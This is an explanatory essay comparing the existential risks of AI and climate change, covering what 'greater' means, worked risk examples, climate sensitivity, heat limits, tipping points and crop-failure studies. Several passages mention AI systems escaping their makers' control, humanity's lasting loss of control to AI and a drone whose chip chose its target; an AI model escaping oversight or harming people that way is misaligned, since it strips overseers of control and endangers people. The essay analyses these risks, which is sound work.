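# Comparing the existential risks of AI and climate change

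## What it means to call one threat greater than another

Some scientists regard climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) as threats to the survival of humanity, or at least of its civilisation. Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air, and the planet has already warmed by more than one degree Celsius. The worry about AI mostly concerns machines that do not exist yet, which could outperform people at nearly everything and escape their makers' control, or give a small group the means to kill or dominate everyone else. Since 2023, scientists, executives and campaigners have publicly disagreed about which threat is greater. Part of their disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because they use the word "greater" in at least five ways.

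The best-known comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI. In a May 2023 interview, reported in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* just after he left Google, he said that he would not like to "devalue" climate change, which he called "a huge risk too", but that AI "might end up being more urgent". His reason was that it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, since "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

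Other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, told Fortune readers that even climate change did not compare to AI. The Hill's *AI pioneer says threat may overshadow climate change* (2023) described Hinton as warning of a more urgent "existential" threat. Hinton did call AI an existential risk elsewhere in the interview, but in the sentence about climate change he said only that AI "might" be more urgent and did not compare the size of the threats.

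The comparison returned in early September 2026, when The Spectator Australia published *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). Days later, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned. Broad and Metz reported in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026) that he left because he feared the laboratories were building machines people could not control. Later that month, Chico Harlan asked in the New York Times whether AI had overtaken climate change as a danger to humanity, in an article that The Star reprinted as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

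Harlan's article contrasts the views of three researchers. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, thinks AI poses the larger risk of ending humanity. He had reviewed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, and has estimated the size of each risk. Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had written the week before that AI was taking up everyone's attention. She argued that the existential threat from climate change, unlike the one from AI, is not hypothetical because it is killing people now, and she cited the summer's heatwaves in Europe and a deadly ice collapse in Nepal. Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen, who specializes in the limits within which the Earth's systems stay stable, told Harlan that nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer,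 and that people might lose control of warming too.

These three speakers hardly contradict one another, perhaps partly because their audiences seldom meet. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes two apocalyptic outlooks among scientifically literate people, one about warming and one about AI, held by almost completely distinct groups. Groups that rarely argue with each other have little occasion to settle what their shared words mean.

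### Extinction, catastrophe and risk factors

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery or a lasting loss of control to AI. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly counts both extinction and "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity" as existential.

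A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can recover. Writers often set the threshold at 10%, which is 800 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. In *A human environmentalism*, the climate writer Bill McKibben reports that Bill Gates thought it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone and that his best guess was a billion deaths. That is just above the threshold, so Gates was forecasting a global catastrophe rather than extinction.

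Climate campaigners tend to use "existential" more loosely. Stokes supported the word by citing deaths that are happening today. But very large numbers of people can die without humanity's future being at stake, so these deaths alone don't show that the threat is existential in the strict sense. That would require a further argument that the present harm could lead to a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

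The last two terms to distinguish are direct risk and risk factor. The direct risk from a hazard is the chance that the hazard itself causes the catastrophe. A risk factor makes other catastrophes more likely without being their immediate cause. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a nuclear war that ends humanity is 0.20% in a stable climate and 0.25% in a hot one, because drought and migration cause conflict between armed states. Warming would not be the immediate cause of the deaths, so an analyst who counts only direct risks would enter zero for this effect, while one who counts risk factors would enter 0.05 percentage points.

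The same choice arises for AI. Broad and Metz list several near-term fears, including that AI could help unskilled but malicious people make viruses. One analyst will count the resulting deaths under pandemics and another under AI. Either practice is defensible if the analyst applies it to both hazards. A comparison is biased toward finding AI the greater threat if it counts deaths from every pathogen made and every missile launched with AI's help, but only deaths from heatstroke for climate change. Adding up the deaths attributed to each hazard does not solve the problem, because a single war might require both a failed harvest and a faulty automated warning system, and an analyst could fairly attribute the whole war to either.

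The two hazards are also connected. Harlan cites an International Energy Agency figure that the electricity use of AI data centres rose 50% in a single year, which makes emissions harder to cut. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject predictions of an imminent apocalypse from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. They consider the reckless expansion of computing in the race towards AGI a bigger threat.

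### Five meanings of "greater"

Ord's claim is about the likelihood of the end of humanity, so testing it requires the probability that each hazard causes extinction, or an existential catastrophe, over the same period. The number of people a hazard has killed so far is a poor guide to that probability, and so is its destructive capacity alone. Broad and Metz report that a gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life, but the probability of that also depends on whether anyone would, or could, distribute it that way.

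Writers who compare likelihoods sometimes compare the likelihoods of different things. Later in September 2026 the Mint columnists Bhattacharya and Bera, in *Our house is on fire*, took up the figure then in circulation, a 10–25% chance that AI destabilises civilisation or even ends human life within about a decade. They called its mathematical basis unscientific, and then wrote that climate change had "even greater odds". Their climate odds include a 33% chance of at least 3 degrees of warming by 2100 under business as usual. But that is the probability of a temperature. The chance that humanity dies out by this route is a product:

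P(extinction through warming of 3 degrees or more) = P(warming of 3 degrees or more) × P(extinction, given that warming)

The last term would have to be about 30% for the product to reach even 10%, the low end of the AI range. For that term, Bhattacharya and Bera offer only the assertion that lasting warming of 2 degrees or more basically means the end for humans. Richardson said only that we do not know whether we could thrive at such temperatures. That is a much weaker claim, and the whole comparison depends on the difference. The AI range is also flawed, because "destabilise" and "end all human life" are different events and one number cannot be the probability of both.

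Stokes's reply fits better with a comparison of expected deaths, which are calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. Climate change is already killing people, and those deaths count at close to full weight. They add a large and fairly certain amount to its total, though the exact size is harder to estimate. McKibben's *From Bad to Better* reports that the Climate Impact Lab at the University of Chicago expects heat to kill 451,000 people in one year, but the forecast concerns an unusually strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that comes and goes on top of the long-term trend, so not all of those deaths can be attributed to climate change.

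The Nepal disaster raises a similar difficulty. McKibben (2026), in *The growing rumble*, quotes a glaciologist whose sensors, 10 kilometres from the site, recorded the highest ground temperature in two years two days before the glacier gave way. Such heat would have loosened the ice from the rock. This is good evidence of a mechanism, and a long warming trend makes such days more frequent, but glaciers also collapsed before the trend began. Stokes's general point still holds, because climate change is killing more people than anyone can yet attribute to AI. Some deaths have been linked to AI, however. The Spectator Australia describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 after its onboard chip chose the final target.

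Expected deaths also depend on whose deaths are counted. McKibben calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" to the world he was born into, by which he means its other creatures as well as its people. A count of human deaths leaves out much of what he fears losing.

Hinton's word "urgent" is primarily about time. He thought the danger from AI was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". Hopkins (2026) complains in the newsletter *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t* that people who quarrel over AI and climate change argue about magnitude "when the real difference is TIME". The forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares when AGI might arrive with when the climate might cross thresholds beyond which parts of it change for good. It concludes that anyone who thinks AGI is really dangerous has reason to put AI safety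 first, because AGI seems to be coming sooner, but it allows that the case is weaker if AGI comes late.

Comparing risks also depends on the time span each estimate covers. A 10% chance of disaster within ten years is about 1.05% a year, while the same 10% spread over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 0.14% a year. If the higher yearly rate lasted until 2100, the total risk would be roughly 54%. A figure for AI over "about a decade" therefore cannot be compared with a figure for climate change "by 2100" without an assumption about the AI risk after that decade.

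A disaster that would come later may need action just as soon. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so emissions cuts made today affect temperatures long after today's politicians have left office, and cuts made in 2090 come too late to limit warming in 2100. AI's harm may also come gradually. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described a slow disaster to Harlan in which people automate one process after another until the whole system runs without them, and then something goes wrong.

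Hinton's reason for his claim concerns which threat is harder to stop, though the claim itself does not. Hopkins draws the same contrast when he describes climate change as a failure of will and AI as a failure of knowledge. The contrast has some merit. Solar power and electric vehicles exist, and Harlan notes that the warming scientists project has fallen from about 4 degrees to 2.6 on present policies. No comparable remedy exists for an AI system more capable than its overseers.

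Knowing a remedy is only part of stopping a threat. Fossil fuels still power most of the world economy, and 2.6 degrees is well above what governments have agreed to tolerate. Richardson's warning also qualifies Hinton's "eventually things will be okay", because part of the warming may continue after people do the right thing if melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more heat and weakened forests take up less carbon. A small number of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and Broad and Metz observe that a company can at present simply shut off a misbehaving system. That might make AI easier to stop than climate change, if the companies and their governments wanted to stop it. Hinton thought they would not. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic", and Daniel reports his view that China would carry on if the United States stopped. The obstacle to stopping AI therefore also looks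 like a failure of will, much as it does with carbon.

The last meaning concerns where to spend the next dollar or the next hour of a diplomat's time. The size of a threat is one factor in that choice. Another is neglectedness, or how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important dangers from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) contrasts the response to AI, which has barely started, with the response to climate change, which includes the Paris Agreement, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions. These comparisons suggest that early work on AI may achieve more because so few people have done it, but they do not show that AI is more dangerous.

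Stokes also makes a claim of this kind when she objects that AI is taking up everyone's attention. She is worried about how limited attention is divided, and she could be right even if Ord is right about extinction. Hinton asked for "comparable resources" for safety in a post that Daniel quotes, but he was comparing safety work with the development of AI. He did not propose taking anything from climate policy, and neither did the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023. Stanford FSI's *Today’s AI Threat* quotes their demand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not rank these risks or mention climate change.

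Hinton's argument about remedies can support spending on either threat. If nobody knows what would make advanced AI safe, another dollar of research might lead to an enormously important discovery or to nothing, while a dollar spent on a solar panel buys a modest and predictable cut in emissions.

### An example with two hazards

Which of two threats is greater can depend on which of these meanings is used. In a hypothetical example, a world of 8 billion people faces two hazards, neither of which represents AI or climate change. Hazard A has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. Hazard B has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, a 90% chance of killing 100 million people, and a 9.9% chance of doing no harm.

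On the chance of extinction A is ten times as great as B. For expected deaths the sums are:

A: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

B: (0.001 × 8 billion) + (0.9 × 100 million) = 8 million + 90 million = 98 million

B therefore causes more expected deaths, and almost all of the difference comes from an outcome that does not threaten humanity's survival. The loss of 100 million people would be among the worst events in history, but it amounts to 1.25% of the population. That is well below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, so a ranking of global catastrophes would exclude B's most probable outcome.

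Extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later, while a world that loses 100 million people can still last as long as it otherwise would have. If F is the number of future people, and we assume for simplicity that the 100 million deaths do not change it, the expected loss from A is 0.01 × (8 billion + F), and the expected loss from B is 0.001 × (8 billion + F) + 90 million. A's expected loss is greater if F exceeds 2 billion, which is about fifteen years of births at the present rate of roughly 130 million a year.

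| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths among the 8 billion alive | 80 million | 98 million |
| Expected lives lost, with 100 billion future people counted | 1.08 billion | 198 million |

Whether to count people who would never be born is an ethical question that measurement can't settle. Some philosophers hold that a life that never begins is a loss in the same way as a life cut short. Others hold that nobody can lose by not being born, so they rank B above A however long humanity might have lasted. Someone with a position in between, who gives a future life a tenth of the weight of a present one, ranks A first when F reaches 20 billion. So Ord and Stokes could agree on every probability and death toll and still disagree about which threat is greater.

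Ranking the threats by where more money would save the most lives may produce yet another order. Suppose a billion dollars could lower A's chance of causing extinction from 1% to 0.98%, or B's chance of killing 100 million people from 90% to 89%. Counting only people alive today, the money would save 1.6 million expected lives if spent on A and 1 million if spent on B, so it should go to A, even though B causes more expected deaths. If the same sum could lower A's chance only to 0.99%, it would save 800,000 expected lives there and should go to B instead. The two cases differ only in how much the money reduces A's risk, since both hazards start out the same size in each.

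Modest changes in the estimates can also reverse the ranking by expected deaths. If A's chance of extinction were 1.3% instead of 1%, its expected deaths would be 104 million, more than B's. A would also rank higher if its chance stayed at 1% but B's likely toll were 75 million instead of 100 million. Estimates for real hazards are much less exact than these figures, and nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction to within a third of a percentage point.

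## Climate models, heat limits and past climates

The risk from climate change is easier to quantify than the risk from AI, because much of the link between emissions and warming is physics. To estimate the direct risk of extinction from warming, researchers first estimate how much carbon dioxide people will emit and how much will stay in the air. They then work out how far that concentration would warm the planet and whether people could live in the resulting climate. The physics used to estimate the warming is fairly good. After that, the estimate depends on what human bodies can stand, on comparisons with the distant past and finally on judgement.

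### From emissions to temperature

Emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises. Carbon dioxide itself makes up about 40 billion tonnes of that total. Roughly 45% of this carbon dioxide stays in the air, and oceans and plants absorb the rest. Every 7.8 billion tonnes left in the air raise the concentration by one part per million (ppm), so a year of emissions at the present rate adds about 2.3 ppm.

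The atmospheric concentration of CO2 was about 280 ppm before industrialisation and is now around 425. If it kept rising by 2.3 ppm a year, it would reach 700 in about 120 years. It would get there sooner if emissions grew, or if warmer oceans and damaged forests absorbed a smaller share of them. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, but emissions have not clearly begun to fall.

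A short formula turns the concentration into a temperature:

warming = S × log2(C/280)

C is the carbon dioxide concentration in ppm, and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of that concentration. The formula uses a logarithm because every doubling adds the same amount of warming, so a rise from 560 to 1,120 ppm has the same effect as a rise from 280 to 560. This is because carbon dioxide already blocks most of the infrared radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, and extra gas adds absorption mainly at the edges of that band.

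At 700 ppm, C/280 is 2.5, and log2(2.5) is 1.32. If S is 3, the warming is 3 × 1.32, or about 4.0°C. If S is 5, it is about 6.6°C.

Both results are for carbon dioxide alone and for a climate that has settled, which takes centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly. They also assume that the concentration stays at 700 ppm throughout. If people stopped emitting, the concentration would fall as the oceans absorbed some of the gas, and the temperature would probably level off near where it stood. The formula gives 1.8°C for today's 425 ppm with S at 3, whereas Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* puts the warming so far at roughly 1.4°C. The ocean's slow warming explains part of the gap. Air pollution also hides some warming by reflecting sunlight, while methane and other gases add warming.

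Sensitivity is the most important uncertain number in the physics. For decades scientists put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C in its Sixth Assessment Report, as the book chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* notes. A likely range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. The IPCC's best estimate was 3°C, and its very likely range, with at least a 90% chance, was 2–5°C. That leaves roughly a 5% chance that sensitivity is above 5°C.

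The table applies the formula to values in that range. Its last two columns give the concentrations needed for 7 and 12 degrees of warming, which matter for the heat limits below.

| Climate sensitivity | Warming at 700 ppm | Concentration for 7°C | Concentration for 12°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 3.3°C | 1,950 ppm | 7,800 ppm |
| 3°C | 4.0°C | 1,410 ppm | 4,480 ppm |
| 4°C | 5.3°C | 940 ppm | 2,240 ppm |
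| 5°C | 6.6°C | 740 ppm | 1,480 ppm |

Some researchers think the true value lies near the bottom of this table. Their evidence includes the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. Satellite measurements show that the imbalance has more than doubled since 2000, and ocean temperature readings from thousands of floats match this, according to Hindustan Times' *The rate at which Earth is absorbing energy is alarming climate scientists*. Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues compared the satellite record with 15 climate models and found that the imbalance reached 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023, about twice what the models predict from the rise in greenhouse gases, as Piacente (2026) reports in *El desequilibrio energético de la Tierra es mucho más extremo*.

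Nobody yet knows why the imbalance is growing. Cleaner factories and ships put fewer reflective particles into the air, and if that is the main cause, the growth may slow once pollution levels off. If clouds are thinning because the surface is warmer, the growth may continue. But the pollution explanation could also mean that the particles were hiding more warming than scientists had assumed. In that case, greenhouse gases must have produced more than the 1.4 degrees of warming observed, and S would have to be higher to account for it.

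In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), former NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues put climate sensitivity (S) at about 4.8°C, relying largely on evidence that the last ice age was colder than earlier reconstructions had suggested. Bill Hare, head of the institute Climate Analytics, also spoke of new evidence for a more sensitive climate in Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025).

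Low clouds over the oceans, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, account for much of the disagreement between models. A team from Caltech and Google ran more than 7,000 detailed simulations at 500 places in the tropical Pacific and found that these clouds amplify warming there (ETV Bharat, *Why Low Clouds Cover Could Soon Stop Shielding Earth From Global Warming*, 2026). The result makes the lowest values of S harder to defend, but one ocean region cannot determine the global value, and none of this evidence establishes that S is 5.

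Under current policies, the concentration should stay well below the figures in the last two columns this century. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses government policies, raised its estimate under current policies from 2.6°C to 2.7°C in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) gave a range of 2.1 to 3.3°C for the earlier estimate.

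The UNEP report includes a rule of thumb that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. If emissions stay flat until 2100, they would add about 1.5°C to today's 1.4°C, for a total of about 2.9°C. The year 2100 is only a conventional endpoint, and UNEP expects temperatures to keep rising after it.

### What the body can stand

Sweating cools people only if the sweat evaporates, and it evaporates poorly in humid air. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which reflects both heat and humidity. When it reaches about 35°C, the temperature of human skin, even a person resting in the shade with a fan and plenty of water can no longer lose the heat their body produces, and would die after a few hours.

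Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber applied this limit to the whole planet in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010). They calculated that some regions would cross it at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 or 12°C, the affected regions would include the places where most people now live. Sherwood and Huber believed that nowhere on Earth had yet reached the limit, but Raymond, Matthews and Horton later found weather stations that had briefly reached it, in *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance* (2020).

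Laboratory work has since shown that the 35°C limit is too high. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues tracked the core temperature of healthy young adults doing light activity in a heated chamber while raising the heat or humidity. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022) reports that core temperature began to climb without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air and 25 to 28°C in hot, dry air. Older people would presumably reach that point at lower wet-bulb temperatures.

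Sherwood and Huber's limit is a theoretical bound on survival for someone at rest, while Vecellio's is the point at which core temperature started to rise in volunteers who were moving about. People who reach this lower limit can still stop, drink or go indoors. It means that dangerous heat will reach far more people at two or three degrees of warming than the 2010 paper implied, but it changes the extinction estimate much less. Even at 12°C of warming, high mountains, polar coasts and buildings with working air conditioning would stay below the limit, and extinction requires that nobody survives in any of these places. Studies of famine, war and collapse address whether the survivors could feed themselves and live in peace.

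### Runaway warming and the geological record

A runaway greenhouse would boil away the oceans and leave no refuge. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and eventually the vapour blocks so much infrared that the planet cannot shed more heat however hot its surface gets. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues, in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (2013), calculated this limit at 282 watts per square metre, compared with the roughly 240 that the Earth now absorbs. They concluded that greenhouse gases could trigger a runaway in theory but that human emissions are probably insufficient.

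Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke got a less reassuring result in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016). When CO2 reached around 1,500 ppm on their simulated water-covered planet, the climate jumped to a stable state with surface temperatures well above 50°C. Earth's continents and drier air may prevent such a jump.

The geological record suggests that Earth can keep its oceans through a large rise in carbon dioxide. About 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *Six-fold increase of atmospheric pCO2 during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* (Wu et al., 2021) estimates that it rose from roughly 430 to 2,500 ppm over some 75,000 years. The oceans remained, although the Sun was about 2% fainter then.

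During the end-Permian extinction, the worst mass extinction known, the planet warmed by about 10°C and more than four-fifths of marine species died out. Carbon dioxide rose sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings, which implies a climate sensitivity of around 3.9°C per doubling if carbon dioxide caused all the warming. Heat was not the only cause of death, because the seas also lost oxygen and became more acidic, and volcanic eruptions released poisonous gases. Some land animals survived, including the ancestors of mammals. The episode shows that warming on this scale can accompany the loss of most species, though it can't show how humans, with buildings and electricity, would fare.

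A milder case, closer to what people might cause, is the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum about 56 million years ago, when the planet warmed by 5 or 6°C. Many small organisms on the deep-sea floor died out, but mammals did well, and early primates spread across the northern continents. This is good evidence that warming of this size need not cause runaway warming or wipe out animals like us.

Carbon entered the air more slowly during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum than it does today, which makes the comparison less comforting. Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos estimated in *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years* (2016) that the release took at least 4,000 years, at no more than about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year. People now release about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year, equivalent to the 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide mentioned above.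 Animals and plants then had thousands of years to move or adapt, and the world was already warm, with little ice. The end-Permian release was also slower on average than today's, although short, intense bursts may not be visible in rocks that old.

### Tipping points

Hare told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that a world at 2.6°C would probably pass several tipping points, after which the changes continue even if the warming stops. He named the death of coral reefs, the Amazon's turn to grassland, the destabilising of ice sheets and the collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat north. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes early findings that such changes can trigger one another in a chain.

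The risk of direct extinction from tipping points depends on how much further warming they cause, and most cause little. A failing Atlantic current would cool northern Europe. Melting ice sheets raise the sea over centuries. Thawing permafrost releases carbon, and the IPCC's central estimate is 18 billion tonnes by 2100 for each degree of warming. Three degrees would thus release 54 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which by UNEP's rule of thumb adds 0.1°C. The top of the IPCC's range would add a little over 0.2°C. Permafrost will keep thawing after 2100, and wetlands and wildfires add to the total, but these amounts are too small to raise warming from three degrees to twelve.

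The breakup of low clouds is a possible tipping point that could push warming past Sherwood and Huber's upper figure. In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (2019), Schneider, Kaul and Pressel simulated the sheets of low cloud that cover parts of the subtropical oceans. Above about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, the sheets broke up, and the loss of their shade warmed the planet by a further 8°C. With S at 3, the formula gives 6.3°C at that concentration, so the total would exceed 14°C. The simulation covered a small patch of cloud and represented the rest of the planet very simply, so the threshold is uncertain. At today's rate of emissions, carbon dioxide would take more than three centuries to reach it.

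### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that outcomes like this, however improbable, should dominate the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that uncertainty about climate sensitivity has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of more extreme values falls slowly. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as that of human height, it falls so quickly that one can ignore extreme values. Weitzman thought climate sensitivity had a fat tail because nobody has observed a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the little data available can't rule out very high values.

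Some invented numbers show why the shape matters. Suppose that the chance of 3 degrees of warming is 40%, of 6 degrees 5%, and of 12 degrees 0.625%, and that the losses are 1, 16 and 256 units. The contributions to the expected loss are then:

3 degrees: 0.40 × 1 = 0.4

6 degrees: 0.05 × 16 = 0.8

12 degrees: 0.00625 × 256 = 1.6

The least likely outcome contributes most. With a thin tail, the chance of 12 degrees might be 1 in 100,000, and its contribution would be less than 0.003. Weitzman proved, in what he called a dismal theorem, that the expected loss is infinite if the tail is fat enough and the loss of well-being grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be done in that case.

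The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. It requires that people would give up nearly everything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin. He argued that the same reasoning applies to asteroids, yet nobody behaves that way toward them. When he tested extreme cases in his own economic model, catastrophe occurred only if climate sensitivity was very high, damages were very steep, and governments failed to respond as the evidence came in.

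Nordhaus argues persuasively that the expected loss from climate change is not infinite. Even the death of everyone is a finite loss to those now alive, and once the loss has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite. Weitzman accepted this but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the ceiling is set, which is also a problem for cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus's assumption that governments will correct course is also open to doubt, given how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and how slowly emissions have responded so far.

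Estimates of the probability of very high climate sensitivity (S) have fallen since Weitzman wrote. Based on the studies available to him, he put the chance that S exceeds 7°C at about 5%. The IPCC now gives roughly the same chance to values above 5°C. His argument is still a good reason to cut emissions as insurance, but it does little to establish how probable extinction is, because even a small probability of catastrophe can account for most of the expected cost.

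### Halstead's estimate and its last step

John Halstead, a researcher who studies threats to humanity's long-term future, tried to estimate that probability in a book-length report in 2022. He divided the problem into emissions, the warming they cause and the effects of that warming. In his summary, *Climate change and longtermism*, he says that the chance of 6°C of warming on current policy once seemed to be above 10% and is now "well below 1%". Burning all the fossil fuels would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

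Those two figures fit the formula. With S at 3, warming of 7°C corresponds to about 1,410 ppm. At that concentration, warming of 9.5°C would require an S of about 4.1, close to the top of the IPCC's likely range. About a sixth of the probability lies above that range. Warming of 12°C would require an S of about 5.1.

Halstead considered heat stress, past warm periods and tipping points, and found no plausible way for any of them to kill everyone. He built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He still took climate change seriously, and his summary describes flooding in Asia, damaged harvests and dangerous heat in the tropics, mostly in countries that did least to cause the warming. Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change is much higher, but it covers more than direct extinction.

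A simple product shows where an estimate like Halstead's comes from and how it could go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that people burn nearly all the fossil fuels, a 5% chance that this leads to 12 degrees or more, and a 1% chance that such warming kills everyone:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

Energy economics and politics are relevant to the first number, and climate science to the second. The third is a guess, and a critic who set it at 50% would get a result of 1 in 4,000.

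A commenter on the LessWrong post *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report* broadly agreed that some people would survive, but did not think such reasoning could justify more than 99.9% confidence and remained worried about runaway warming. This is a fair objection to any very small estimate. If there is a 1% chance that the models have missed something important, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, the omission alone contributes a 1 in 10,000 risk, ten times Halstead's figure. That number is no better founded than his, but the calculation shows that below a certain level the estimate mostly reflects how far one trusts the models.

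A climate model can calculate the temperature and humidity in Karachi in 2150 for a given path of emissions, and a physiologist can say how long someone could work outdoors in those conditions. Neither calculation includes how people would respond or produces a probability of human extinction, and more powerful computers would not change that. Researchers who publish such a probability have supplied the step from climate conditions to extinction themselves.

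## Studies of food, conflict and societal collapse

Halstead's estimate covers only the direct risk. Warming might do its worst damage indirectly, for example if harvests fail in several countries at once, governments stop exporting food, and hunger and displacement lead to war. Colin Butler's review *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization* (2018) points out that a heatwave alone is unlikely to ruin an economy for a decade, let alone bring down civilisation, and that it would need "social co-factors" to do that.

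Research on these indirect routes is fairly new. In *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* (2021), Simon Beard and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk acknowledged that there was no clear and credible mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. They suggested looking for one by asking which vital system a threat could break, how the damage would spread globally, and why people would fail to prevent it. They were most interested in "death spirals", in which a failing society damages the ecosystems it depends on, and the damage weakens the society further.

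A year later, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, set out a research agenda for the worst outcomes. It covers extreme climate states, routes to mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and ways of combining these into one assessment. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of at least 25% of the world's population, instead of the usual 10%, together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They call a 10% loss "global decimation". They admit that both thresholds are partly arbitrary, but a 25% loss, unlike a 10% loss, would have no historical precedent.

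Kemp and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" because its usual definition depends on humanity's long-term potential, a concept they consider too ambiguous for scientific work. The catastrophes they study therefore differ from those whose probability Ord estimates.

### Crop failures in several regions at once

A few regions, known as breadbaskets, grow most of the grain that countries trade. A bad harvest in one usually does limited harm because importers can buy from the others. *Shifting dominant periods in extreme climate impacts under global warming* (2025) defines crop failures as events that occur one year in 40 in a pre-industrial climate. Suppose three breadbaskets each have failures at that rate. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 years. If warming makes each failure four times as frequent, they coincide once in 1,000 years.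 They could coincide far more often if one weather pattern, such as a strong El Niño, brought drought to all three.

In the most widely cited calculation of this kind, Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year as 7% at 2 degrees of warming and 86% at 4 degrees. *Climate Endgame* repeats these numbers but mistakes the four countries' 87% share of maize exports for their share of production. The calculation assumes that breeders will not develop varieties that tolerate heat better. It also measures losses against present harvests, so the 86% partly reflects lower average yields at 4 degrees as well as more unusually bad years.

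Projections of the average food supply are less alarming. Critics of Beard and colleagues objected that studies typically estimate losses of 20% or less for major crops with 5 degrees of warming, while forecasts of yield growth by 2050 range from 25% to 150%. Beard and colleagues answered that they were concerned with rapid disruptions to the food supply. These positions are compatible, since many harvests could still fail in the same year even if the world grows more food than today in most years.

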